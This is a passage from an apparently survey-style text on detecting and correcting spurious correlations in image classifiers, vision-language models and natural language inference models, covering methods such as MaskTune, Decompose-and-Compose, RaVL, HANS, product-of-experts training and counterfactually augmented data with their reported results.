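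Recent architectures still rely on backgrounds, but the curve of declining recognition differs depending on whether the distance between object and background is based on a dictionary hierarchy or on text. Natural backgrounds mostly interfered with recognition, while some human environments, such as interiors or streets, made a mismatched object easier to recognise.

Bersch and colleagues also examined a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and combines them into one answer. In some of its errors, many patches still pointed to the right object. Using the patch evidence to re-rank the candidate answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the procedure. This fits the earlier finding that networks can represent a core feature without relying on it.

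The corresponding test for texture uses cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one class with the texture of another. The class the network predicts shows whether it relied on outline or texture. Kirichenko and colleagues' figures on shape and texture in the previous section come from such images.

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular cue beforehand. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search for unknown cues in a frozen network, using only a held-out set with ordinary class labels. For each class, they cut the images that the network assigns to it into patches and record the activations in a late layer. They then approximate each activation as a sum of a few recurring directions with non-negative coefficients. Each direction is a concept, which can be inspected by looking at the patches that activate it most.

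The next step uses the network's mistakes. For each misclassified image, the method computes how the activations would have to change to lower the loss, takes one step that way, and notes which concepts switch on or off. A waterbird that the network missed already has the body of a waterbird, so what the step adds is more likely to be sea. Similarly, for a landbird that the network took for a waterbird, the step tends to remove sea. The score for each concept is

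score = ½ × (share of missed images where the step switches the concept on + share of falsely included images where it switches the concept off)

with changes in the opposite direction subtracted from each share. If the step adds the sea concept to 80% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of the false ones, the score is 0.7. On Waterbirds, concepts scoring above 0.55 mostly showed background.

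Vitry and colleagues then subtracted the high-scoring concepts from the activations at test time, without retraining. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds, whereas removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The concepts found there matched hair shape and length better than sex. Sex is hard to capture in a single patch because it shows in many parts of a face at once. These accuracies are well below those of Just Train Twice in the previous section, although the networks differ. The method is probably most useful for finding a cue that a stronger method can then correct for.

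### Recombining foregrounds and backgrounds

The most direct correction is to train on images whose backgrounds carry no information about the label. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, and it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than a network trained on the originals. It lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the background helps. They needed annotated boxes around the objects to build this training set.

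Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, let the network itself locate the parts. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network normally and freeze everything except its last layer.
2. From each batch of training images, select those with the lowest loss. Most of them come from the majority groups, such as waterbirds on water.
3. For each selected image, compute an attribution map, which scores how much each pixel contributed to the answer. Hide the lowest-scoring 20% of the pixels, then 40%, and so on, recording the loss each time. The loss barely changes at first, then climbs steeply once the hidden part includes pixels the network needs. The bend in this curve determines a mask m, which is 1 for the pixels to keep and 0 for the rest.
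4. Pair the image x with an image x′ from another class, whose mask is m′, and combine them:

   new image = m × x + (1 − m) × (1 − m′) × x′ + (1 − m) × m′ × b

The first term keeps the important part of x, and the second fills in the surroundings from x′. The third uses b, the average colour of the batch, to fill the hole left by removing the object from x′. The new image gets the label of x.
5. Retrain the last layer on the original loss plus α times the loss on the new images, where α is a constant the user tunes.

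The method combines a waterbird on water with a landbird on land to produce an image of a waterbird on land. It therefore creates examples of the rarest group without group labels for the training images.

However, the map in step 3 highlights whatever the network used, which may be either the object or the spurious part. On Waterbirds, the bird's pixels had the higher average score. On Dominoes, a dataset that stacks a digit on a photograph, the digit scored higher even though the photograph determines the label. Noohdani and colleagues therefore run the method under both assumptions and keep the version with the better worst-group accuracy on a validation set. This still requires group labels for the validation images.

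The table gives their worst-group accuracies. MetaShift is a collection of photographs sorted by context, and the next part describes MaskTune.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8% | 41.7% | 61.3% | 72.8% |
| MaskTune | 86.4% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 65.8% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% | 90.0% |

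Decompose-and-Compose performs about as well as DFR on two datasets and better on MetaShift, although DFR also trains on group labels. It does worse than DFR on CelebA, which Noohdani and colleagues explain by distinguishing spurious parts of an image from spurious attributes of the object. In CelebA, the volume of the hair correlates with the hair-colour label, and cutting the image into parts cannot separate the hair from its volume.

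### Masking, restyling and repainting

*MaskTune* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) masks the features a trained network already relies on, to make it learn others. After standard training, the method computes an attribution map for every training image and masks the pixels that score more than two standard deviations above that image's average. It then trains the network for one pass over the masked images at a low learning rate. In the paper's experiments, longer training or a higher rate made the network lose useful features.

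MaskTune needs no group labels, even for tuning. Without them, it reached 78.0% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 47.2% for standard training and 40.6% for Just Train Twice without its labelled validation set.

On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 86.4%, but Taghanaki and colleagues had first corrected the dataset, in which some backgrounds already contained birds and some landbirds were mislabeled. They attribute the higher accuracy of standard training, compared with the 60% reported in 2019, to these corrections, though careful tuning alone had brought it to 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. Noohdani and colleagues' table includes the same 86.4%, so its Waterbirds column may mix results from two versions of the dataset.

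MaskTune assumes that the network relies mainly on the spurious part of the image. Noohdani and colleagues found that this was true on Dominoes, yet MaskTune scored seven points below standard training there. Hiding the spurious part evidently does not guarantee that the network will learn to use the rest well in one pass of training.

Style transfer repaints a photograph with the texture of another picture. This keeps the shape, but the texture no longer indicates the class. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training a whole network on images without their original texture can make it rely mostly on shape. Generative models can also produce counterfactual examples, in which one factor, such as the background, changes and the rest stays the same.

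Taghanaki and colleagues list results for these approaches on ImageNet-9, including numbers that Sauer and Geiger published in 2021. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Training | Original images | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | 89.8% | 75.6% | 14.2 |
| Restyled images only | 89.2% | 73.1% | 63.7% | 9.4 |
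| Restyled and ordinary images | 94.7% | 85.9% | 78.5% | 7.4 |
| Generated counterfactuals and ordinary images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| MaskTune | 95.6% | 91.1% | 78.6% | 12.5 |

Generated counterfactuals most reduced the gap between accuracy on same-class backgrounds and accuracy on random ones, but more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on same-class backgrounds. Training only on restyled images also narrowed the gap, but it made the network worse on every test. MaskTune improved accuracy on both kinds of background and left the gap almost unchanged. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if accuracy on random backgrounds has risen. The last three rows of the table are within two points of each other on that accuracy.

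### Finding and correcting spurious regions

Masks and recombined images suit classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Models like CLIP learn from captions instead, and people often fine-tune them on small specialised collections, such as X-rays with doctors' reports. If most butterflies in a collection sit on flowers, the model may link the word "butterfly" to flowers. In *RaVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) look for such links in individual image regions.

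RaVL divides each image in a labelled validation set into regions and groups similar regions into clusters, so that flowers might form one cluster and butterflies another. It then examines the images that the model gets wrong. If the region that most supports the wrong answer rarely belongs to a given cluster, RaVL drops that cluster. It ranks the remaining clusters by how much their presence changes accuracy. For one cluster and one class, the measure is

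performance gap = w × (accuracy with the feature − accuracy without it)

w = 2 × (number of images in the smaller set) / (number in both sets)

Suppose the model recognises 95% of butterflies with flowers and 45% of those without. With 50 images of each kind, w is 1 and the gap is 0.5. With 90 and 10 images, w is 0.2 and the gap is 0.1, so differences based on only a few images have less weight. RaVL adds up the absolute gaps over all classes.

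Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on 654 models after planting known correlations in their fine-tuning data. On average, 61.8% of the ten highest-ranked results for each model were correct, compared with 21.2% for random ranking. The four earlier methods did no better than chance on the full set, so the 191% improvement the paper reports over the closest alternative is an improvement over random ranking. A fairer comparison uses the 168 models that had learned the planted correlation most strongly, where RaVL scored 91.1% and the best earlier method scored 42.0%.

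To correct the model, RaVL fine-tunes it with a loss that rewards matching the text to relevant image regions and discourages the spurious links found earlier. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 8.2%. RaVL was thus considerably better at finding the spurious regions than at correcting the model.

### Cues that cover the whole image

The methods above require the spurious feature to be confined to part of the image. Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that MaskTune may fail if a camera or medical device slightly changes every pixel value. Masking some pixels leaves the same trace in all the others. Decompose-and-Compose should have the same problem, because a bird cut from a heavily compressed photograph keeps both its compression artifacts and its label when it is pasted onto a new background.

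Generated images may not help either. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network entirely on images from the image generator Stable Diffusion and compressed all of them identically. The network was still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. Generators seem to reproduce the traces of compression and resizing in their training data.

To measure that sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues classify each test photograph twice by its nearest neighbours among the training photographs. In one run, the training photographs of the correct class share the test photograph's compression setting and all others have a different one. The other run reverses this. For a standard ResNet-50, accuracy differed by 2.7 points between the runs. The difference was 4.2 points in the same test with resizing, and 3.5 in a similar test with different types of camera.

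Augmentation, which alters training images at random, reduced all three differences. Changing colours, converting images to greyscale and blurring lowered them to 1.4, 1.8 and 1.6 points. These operations disturb fine pixel patterns everywhere but mostly leave the object recognisable, so ordinary accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 77.3%. Accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

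To correct an existing network, Stojnić and colleagues add one linear layer after its features. They first train a classifier to predict the compression setting from the layer's output, then train the layer to make the classifier fail while keeping the features close to the originals. Ten rounds of this reduced the differences to 0.8, 2.3 and 2.3 points. Although the training used only compression labels, it also reduced the differences for resizing and cameras. Adding augmentation brought the differences down to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.6 points, with an ordinary accuracy of 76.5%.

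Müller and Berens compared several methods of this general type on medical images. Feature disentanglement splits a network's internal representation into a part z₁, which predicts the disease, and a part z₂, which predicts the spurious feature. Training minimises

average of the two prediction losses + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One measure of dependence is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent. Another is mutual information, which an additional network has to estimate during training. Every training image needs a label for the spurious feature, so the method can only remove a cue that somebody has already identified.

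Müller and Berens used two medical tasks. The first was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. The spurious feature was a filter that removes a narrow band of spatial frequencies from the whole image, which resembles the effect of a particular scanner. The second was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature. In training, 95% of the images followed the correlation, and in the hardest test 95% went against it. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen image with the disease above one without it, so 50% is chance.

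| Method | Eye scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74% | 46% |
| Rebalancing the groups | 90% | 84% |
| Distance correlation | 88% | 49% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98% | 85% |
| Mutual information | 97% | 85% |

Disentanglement therefore works on a cue that no mask could isolate. On the X-rays, however, simple rebalancing achieved nearly all of the gain, and distance correlation alone achieved almost none. The advantage of the combined method is that it leaves less information about the patient's sex in z₁. A separate classifier could predict sex from z₁ with 67% accuracy after rebalancing, but only 54% after the combined method. This matters if someone later retrains the last layer, because retraining can make the model rely on a suppressed cue again.

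Another penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, did poorly. This may be because it pushes z₁ and z₂ towards the same distribution, and two quantities with the same distribution can still depend on each other completely. With this penalty and rebalancing, the filter in the eye scans could be predicted from z₁ with 96% accuracy, compared with 84% after standard training.

Whether correction is worth the effort also depends on the strength of the correlation. On a dataset of handwritten digits where stroke thickness was the spurious feature, no method did much better than standard training until more than 85% of the images followed the correlation. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points.

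### Large vision-language models

Large vision-language models answer free-form questions about images and are trained on enormous, varied collections. Nobody can list all the groups in these collections, so testing has to start from the model's errors. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the SpuriVerse benchmark this way in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*.

GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then flagged 1,717 of these errors as likely results of a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

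To check each case, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the suspected feature and one without it. Stable Diffusion then generated ten images of each scene. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the images with the feature. This left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one real image and ten synthetic ones. The largest categories were distraction by the most prominent object in the scene (37.1%) and objects that usually appear together (33.1%).

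All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested on the real images scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. Two open models did best, at 37.9%. The best proprietary model scored 37.1% in the preprint and 35.0% in the conference version. These scores exaggerate the models' weakness, because GPT-4o had failed all of these questions and other models tend to make similar errors. The synthetic images are a better guide. OpenAI's o3, which played no part in selecting the cases, scored 50.0% on them and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so these scores describe only that generation.

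Prompting GPT-4o to name possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the real images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Prompting it only to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 25.0%.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on about 80% of the types and tested them on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the real images of the types left out of fine-tuning and on ordinary questions.

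| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen types | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, unseen types | Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Real images with spurious features | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic images with spurious features | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

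Training on some types clearly helped on others. The synthetic images helped most, partly because they outnumbered the real ones ten to one. But training on them also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, by 14 points for Qwen and nearly 17 for Llama. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on shortcuts for some of that accuracy, and that training made them rely more on the whole scene.

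The models may have learned to distrust whichever answer looks most obvious rather than to look at the evidence. In every training question with a spurious feature, the tempting answer was wrong, so this habit could improve accuracy on unseen types. It would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, and accuracy on those did fall. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of that loss but gave up part of the gain, as we would expect under either explanation. Training on scenes where the same feature is sometimes misleading and sometimes helpful would better test whether the models had learned to look at the evidence.

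## Correcting text classifiers

Removing a word from a sentence often changes what the sentence means, whereas a photograph's background can be removed without altering the object. Researchers have therefore mostly corrected text classifiers by training them together with a second model that already exploits the spurious cue, or by having people rewrite the training texts.

Much of this work uses natural language inference, the task in the MultiNLI dataset. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and then a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral.

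### Clues in the hypothesis

SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, takes its premises from photo captions. Crowdworkers read each caption and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) checked whether the workers' habits revealed the labels, using a hypothesis-only test that trains a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so this classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, where always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

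Word choice explains much of this. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a purpose or an adjective that the caption didn't support. For contradictions, they used negation words, as in MultiNLI, or wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

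The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. They showed workers a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

Models that see both sentences seem to use these clues too. The best of three networks that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of the remaining pairs may be harder for other reasons, so the gap may overstate how much the clues help.

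Discarding the easy pairs does not solve the problem, because it can create new clues. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a pair is neutral or entailed. Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may share writing patterns that differ from the crowdworkers'.

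### Word overlap and the HANS test

Another clue involves both sentences. Workers often made an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise, so a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words usually follows from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out whether models rely on this. It covers three rules of thumb:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any sentence made from its words.
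- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words.
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it.

HANS has 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 sentence templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues took BERT, a language network pretrained on a large text collection, and trained it on MultiNLI. The table shows how often each rule holds in the MultiNLI training data and how accurate BERT was on HANS.

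| Rule | Example where it fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

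The same network scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test set. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample of HANS and three linguists scored 97%. The crowdworkers made mistakes about equally often on both halves, which suggests that they weren't following the rules.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data for BERT's errors on HANS. BERT does well on grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects, yet it got every HANS pair with the two swapped wrong. After they added 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT was almost perfect on new pairs from those templates. It did less well on unfamiliar constructions. On a separate overlap test about comparisons, accuracy on the pairs without entailment rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

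A low HANS score can have causes other than word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. RoBERTa scored 56.2% on such pairs from HANS and 93.6% on such pairs from MultiNLI. The HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "probably", so part of the gap comes from unfamiliar grammar.

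### Is every single-word clue spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This includes words that, unlike the background of a bird photo, are relevant to the label, such as "not" when the task is to decide whether two sentences conflict. In film reviews, for example, "amazing" usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows that it can appear in sarcasm or after a negation, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. In their view, meaning comes from how words combine, so a dataset that tests understanding should make all labels equally likely given any single word.

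They also model how a dataset comes to violate this condition. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and whenever a writer thinks of a negative example containing a certain word, the writer discards it with probability r and starts again. In the finished dataset,

share of examples with the word that are positive = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 this is 50%, and with r = 0.5 it is 67%. Collecting more examples the same way does not change the share. It does make the deviation easier to detect, as the usual test statistic shows:

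z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a word appears with one of three labels 36% of the time instead of 33.3%. If the word occurs 100 times, z is 0.6, which could easily be chance, but if it occurs 10,000 times, z is 5.7, which is significant even after correcting for testing all 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary. By this test a great many SNLI words are clues, including "for", "to" and "near".

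Models appear to learn these weak clues as well. Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI model single-word inputs. On average, its probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked. Single-word inputs are unnatural, so this only roughly measures how the model treats the words in real sentences.

Joshi and colleagues reply that this view lumps together two kinds of feature. They distinguish them with two probabilities:

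- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the feature would lose its label if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example without the feature or the label would gain the label if someone added the feature.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change the verdict. The "not" in the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is necessary. If the premise says that the differential adds up to a large sum over time, the hypothesis contradicts it, but with "not" blanked out, nobody could determine the label. The word isn't sufficient, though, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Word overlap is also necessary but not sufficient.

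Both sides agree that a model shouldn't answer from "not" alone, but they disagree about what a correction should aim for. Gardner and colleagues want the word to be uninformative across the dataset, while Joshi and colleagues point out that a necessary word can correlate with the label even in perfectly collected data. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) likewise separates the requirement that single words carry no information from the causal idea of spuriousness. The choice depends partly on what the model is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps if the goal is to sort real reviews accurately.

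The distinction also matters for correction. Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap with an irrelevant feature, a "!!" that they added to the ends of some hypotheses. For each feature, they balanced the labels among pairs with it and among pairs without it, then trained RoBERTa on one set and tested it on the other. For "!!", the choice of training set made little difference. For overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, particularly on entailments. The two kinds of pairs require different skills, such as the vocabulary to recognise that "the whole week" means "the entire week" and the world knowledge to recognise that northern Canada is cold.

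They then erased each feature from the network's internal representation by repeatedly removing the directions that a linear classifier could use to predict it. Erasing "!!" hardly affected accuracy, but erasing overlap sharply lowered accuracy on pairs with high overlap and no entailment. Disentanglement, which worked for scanner traces in medical images, is therefore risky when the label depends on the word or pattern being erased.

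### Training with a bias-only model

A product of experts lets the main model see the whole text but gives it little to gain from the clue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe the method in two stages. They first train a bias-only model, such as a small classifier that sees only measures of word overlap, and freeze it. Then they train the main model on the product of the two models' probabilities. If the bias-only model gives label c the probability b_c and the main model gives it p_c, then with three labels

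combined probability of c = p_c × b_c / (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + p₃b₃)

loss = −log(combined probability of the true label)

Only the main model's parameters change during this stage, and at test time the main model works alone.

An untrained main model gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3, so the combined probabilities equal those of the bias-only model. If the bias-only model gives the true label 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9 = 0.11. If it gives the true label 0.05, the loss is −log 0.05 = 3.0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score for the true label has a magnitude of 1 minus that label's combined probability. This is 0.1 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, so the main model learns mostly from examples that the bias-only model gets wrong.

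The main model also has to become unusually confident on the examples that the bias-only model gets wrong. Suppose the bias-only model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, where the first label is correct, and the main model has improved to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The combined probability of the correct label is 0.04 / 0.135 = 0.30, so the loss is still 1.2.

Another option is to weight each training example by 1 − b, where b is the bias-only model's probability for the true label. This works poorly when the clue only rules out a label. Clark and colleagues tested this by adding a token to MultiNLI examples that almost always named a wrong label. The bias-only model then gave the true label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example, so the weights were nearly equal. With the token randomised at test time, standard training scored 68.1%, weighting 70.4% and the product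 of experts 77.3%. A model trained with random tokens scored 78.9%.

Multiplying the two models' predictions is justified if the clue and the rest of the text are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second token that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model learned to offset the bias-only model's prediction in advance, giving the label that token indicated a probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%.

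To prevent this, Clark and colleagues had the main model learn how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, by multiplying log b by a learned number g. That brought the figure to 34.5%. On some real datasets, however, g shrank towards zero and the main model learned the clue. An extra penalty stopped this, but they had to choose its strength on the test set, so the results with the penalty are optimistic.

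For HANS, their bias-only model used five measures of word overlap. The results for BERT were:

| Training method | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Weighting by 1 − b | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Product with learned trust | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| Product with learned trust and penalty | 66.2% | 84.0% |

The simplest method did best here, although scores varied a lot between runs. All the corrections scored well below BERT's near-perfect results after training on the HANS templates. But they required much less knowledge of the test, since building the bias-only model takes only a general suspicion that word overlap is a spurious cue.

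*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) drops even this requirement. It trains a weak model in the ordinary way and uses it as the bias-only model, assuming that a weak model will mostly learn the clues. As with Learning from Failure, this works less well if the weak model also learns part of the real task.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applied the method to SNLI with a hypothesis-only model, whose strongest cues for contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Leaving out the product of experts lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.20 points. This is weak evidence that the method corrected reliance on such cues, because the SNLI test set contains the same cues as the training set.

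### Counterfactually augmented data

The most direct way to show a model which words matter is to change them. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) recruited workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform to edit texts so that a different label applied. Workers had to keep the text coherent and make only the necessary changes. One worker changed a film's "worst ever" scene to its "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. For natural language inference, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis, and other workers checked the new labels. Workers took about five minutes to edit a review and earned $0.65 for it, and the whole project cost $10,778.

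Training on the original and edited texts together weakens every clue that the workers left unchanged. If "horror" appears in a negative review and a worker makes the review positive without changing that word, the word now appears once with each label. A simple word-based classifier trained only on original reviews scored 80% on originals and 51% on edited ones, which is no better than guessing. Adding the edited reviews to the training data raised these scores to 84% and 87%.

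The gains extended to other kinds of review. The table compares two BERT models, each trained on about 3,400 film reviews.

| Training reviews | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| Half originals, half edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

Across five types of model and the three outside datasets, the edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons. For inference, they also made the label harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. A network given only the hypothesis scored 69% on SNLI after training on all 500,000 original pairs, and 44% after training on 8,300 original and edited pairs. Training on 8,300 original pairs gave 60%, so the smaller training set accounts for 9 points of the 25-point drop.

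Less revealing hypotheses did not make models better on other datasets. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained one RoBERTa model on the 8,300 pairs and another on equally many ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested both on MultiNLI. The edits gave no advantage. Adding them to the 1,700 original pairs did help, but any extra data would have. The edited set contained only about 70% as many distinct word sequences as the ordinary one, because each edit repeats most of its source.

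One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation but leaves the label unchanged. The model trained with edits did worse on this test than the model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The workers had probably strengthened the correlation between negation and contradiction, since "no" was among the words they inserted most often when turning an entailment into a contradiction.

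Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the uneven gains to the features that workers leave unedited. Suppose the hypothesis says that two children are eating, and the worker changes "eating" to "drinking". From this pair, the model learns that the verb matters. But "two" now appears with both labels, just as "horror" did, so the model learns to ignore it, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. In a simplified linear model, they prove that incomplete edits are worse than none if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the core features' combined strength, measured by the squared distance between the classes.

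They found the same pattern in real data by sorting the SNLI edits by type. A model trained on edits that only insert words scored 79.3% on new pairs of that type, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary pairs. On pairs where the edit changed a negation, the insertion-trained model scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary pairs. Training on more types of edit, with the amount of data fixed, raised accuracy on MultiNLI.

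Gardner and colleagues derive a rule for people who commission edits. Edits that change a given word should change the label about half the time if the edited texts, taken without the originals, are to be free of single-word clues. In one set of edited yes-or-no questions, the median rate was 43%, and nearly all the single-word clues had disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited texts contained about as many clues as the originals. The rule assumes that edits to different words are independent, which real edits are not, so Gardner and colleagues offer it only as guidance.

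### When the text causes the label, and when the label causes the text

Even without edited texts, training can penalise a model whose predictions vary with the spurious feature. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), by Veitch and colleagues, calls a model counterfactually invariant if its prediction for a text would be the same had the spurious feature been different. Nobody observes that alternative text, so training has to enforce a statistical condition that invariance implies. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

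Suppose film critics form an opinion and then write it down, so that the label (their opinion) causes the text. If genre is the spurious feature and critics like 70% of dramas but 40% of comedies, a perfect classifier also calls 70% of dramas and 40% of comedies positive. A penalty on any overall difference between genres would therefore penalize correct predictions. The penalty should instead compare dramas with comedies within each label, where a perfect classifier shows no difference.

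When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. Suppose reviews of books and of electronics are equally good, but book readers vote more generously. A classifier that scores only the quality of the writing gives both categories the same distribution of scores, so it incurs no penalty for the overall difference between them. It would incur one if the categories were compared within each label, because the book reviews voted helpful include weaker ones and score lower on average than the electronics reviews voted helpful.

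It is not always obvious whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. SNLI workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so Joshi and He treat the label as the cause in inference and sentiment data. A year later, Joshi and colleagues treated the words as the cause, since changing "not" changes the correct answer. They add that invariance is the wrong goal for such words, whichever direction is correct. Invariance is appropriate for words like a director's name in a film review, which should not affect the prediction.

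### Edits written by language models

Language models have made edits much cheaper. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated rewrites of film reviews that stay close to the original but change more than the minimum. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on familiar and unfamiliar data, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. This fits Joshi and He's finding that variety matters. Jaimes (2025) chose SNLI pairs containing two-word phrases that correlated suspiciously with a label, then used a language model to edit the premises so that the label changed.

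Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use such edits to check whether a model relies on a clue at all. A correlation in the data doesn't establish this, and neither does Gardner and colleagues' test. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
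2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A screening step looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. It keeps the pattern if the classifier predicts that label more often there than on examples without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the pattern counts as a clue that the classifier uses.
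5. The code for the confirmed patterns sorts the training data into groups, which methods such as last-layer retraining can then use.

The edits in Step 4 change the clue and keep the label, which is the opposite of what Kaushik and colleagues' edits do. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

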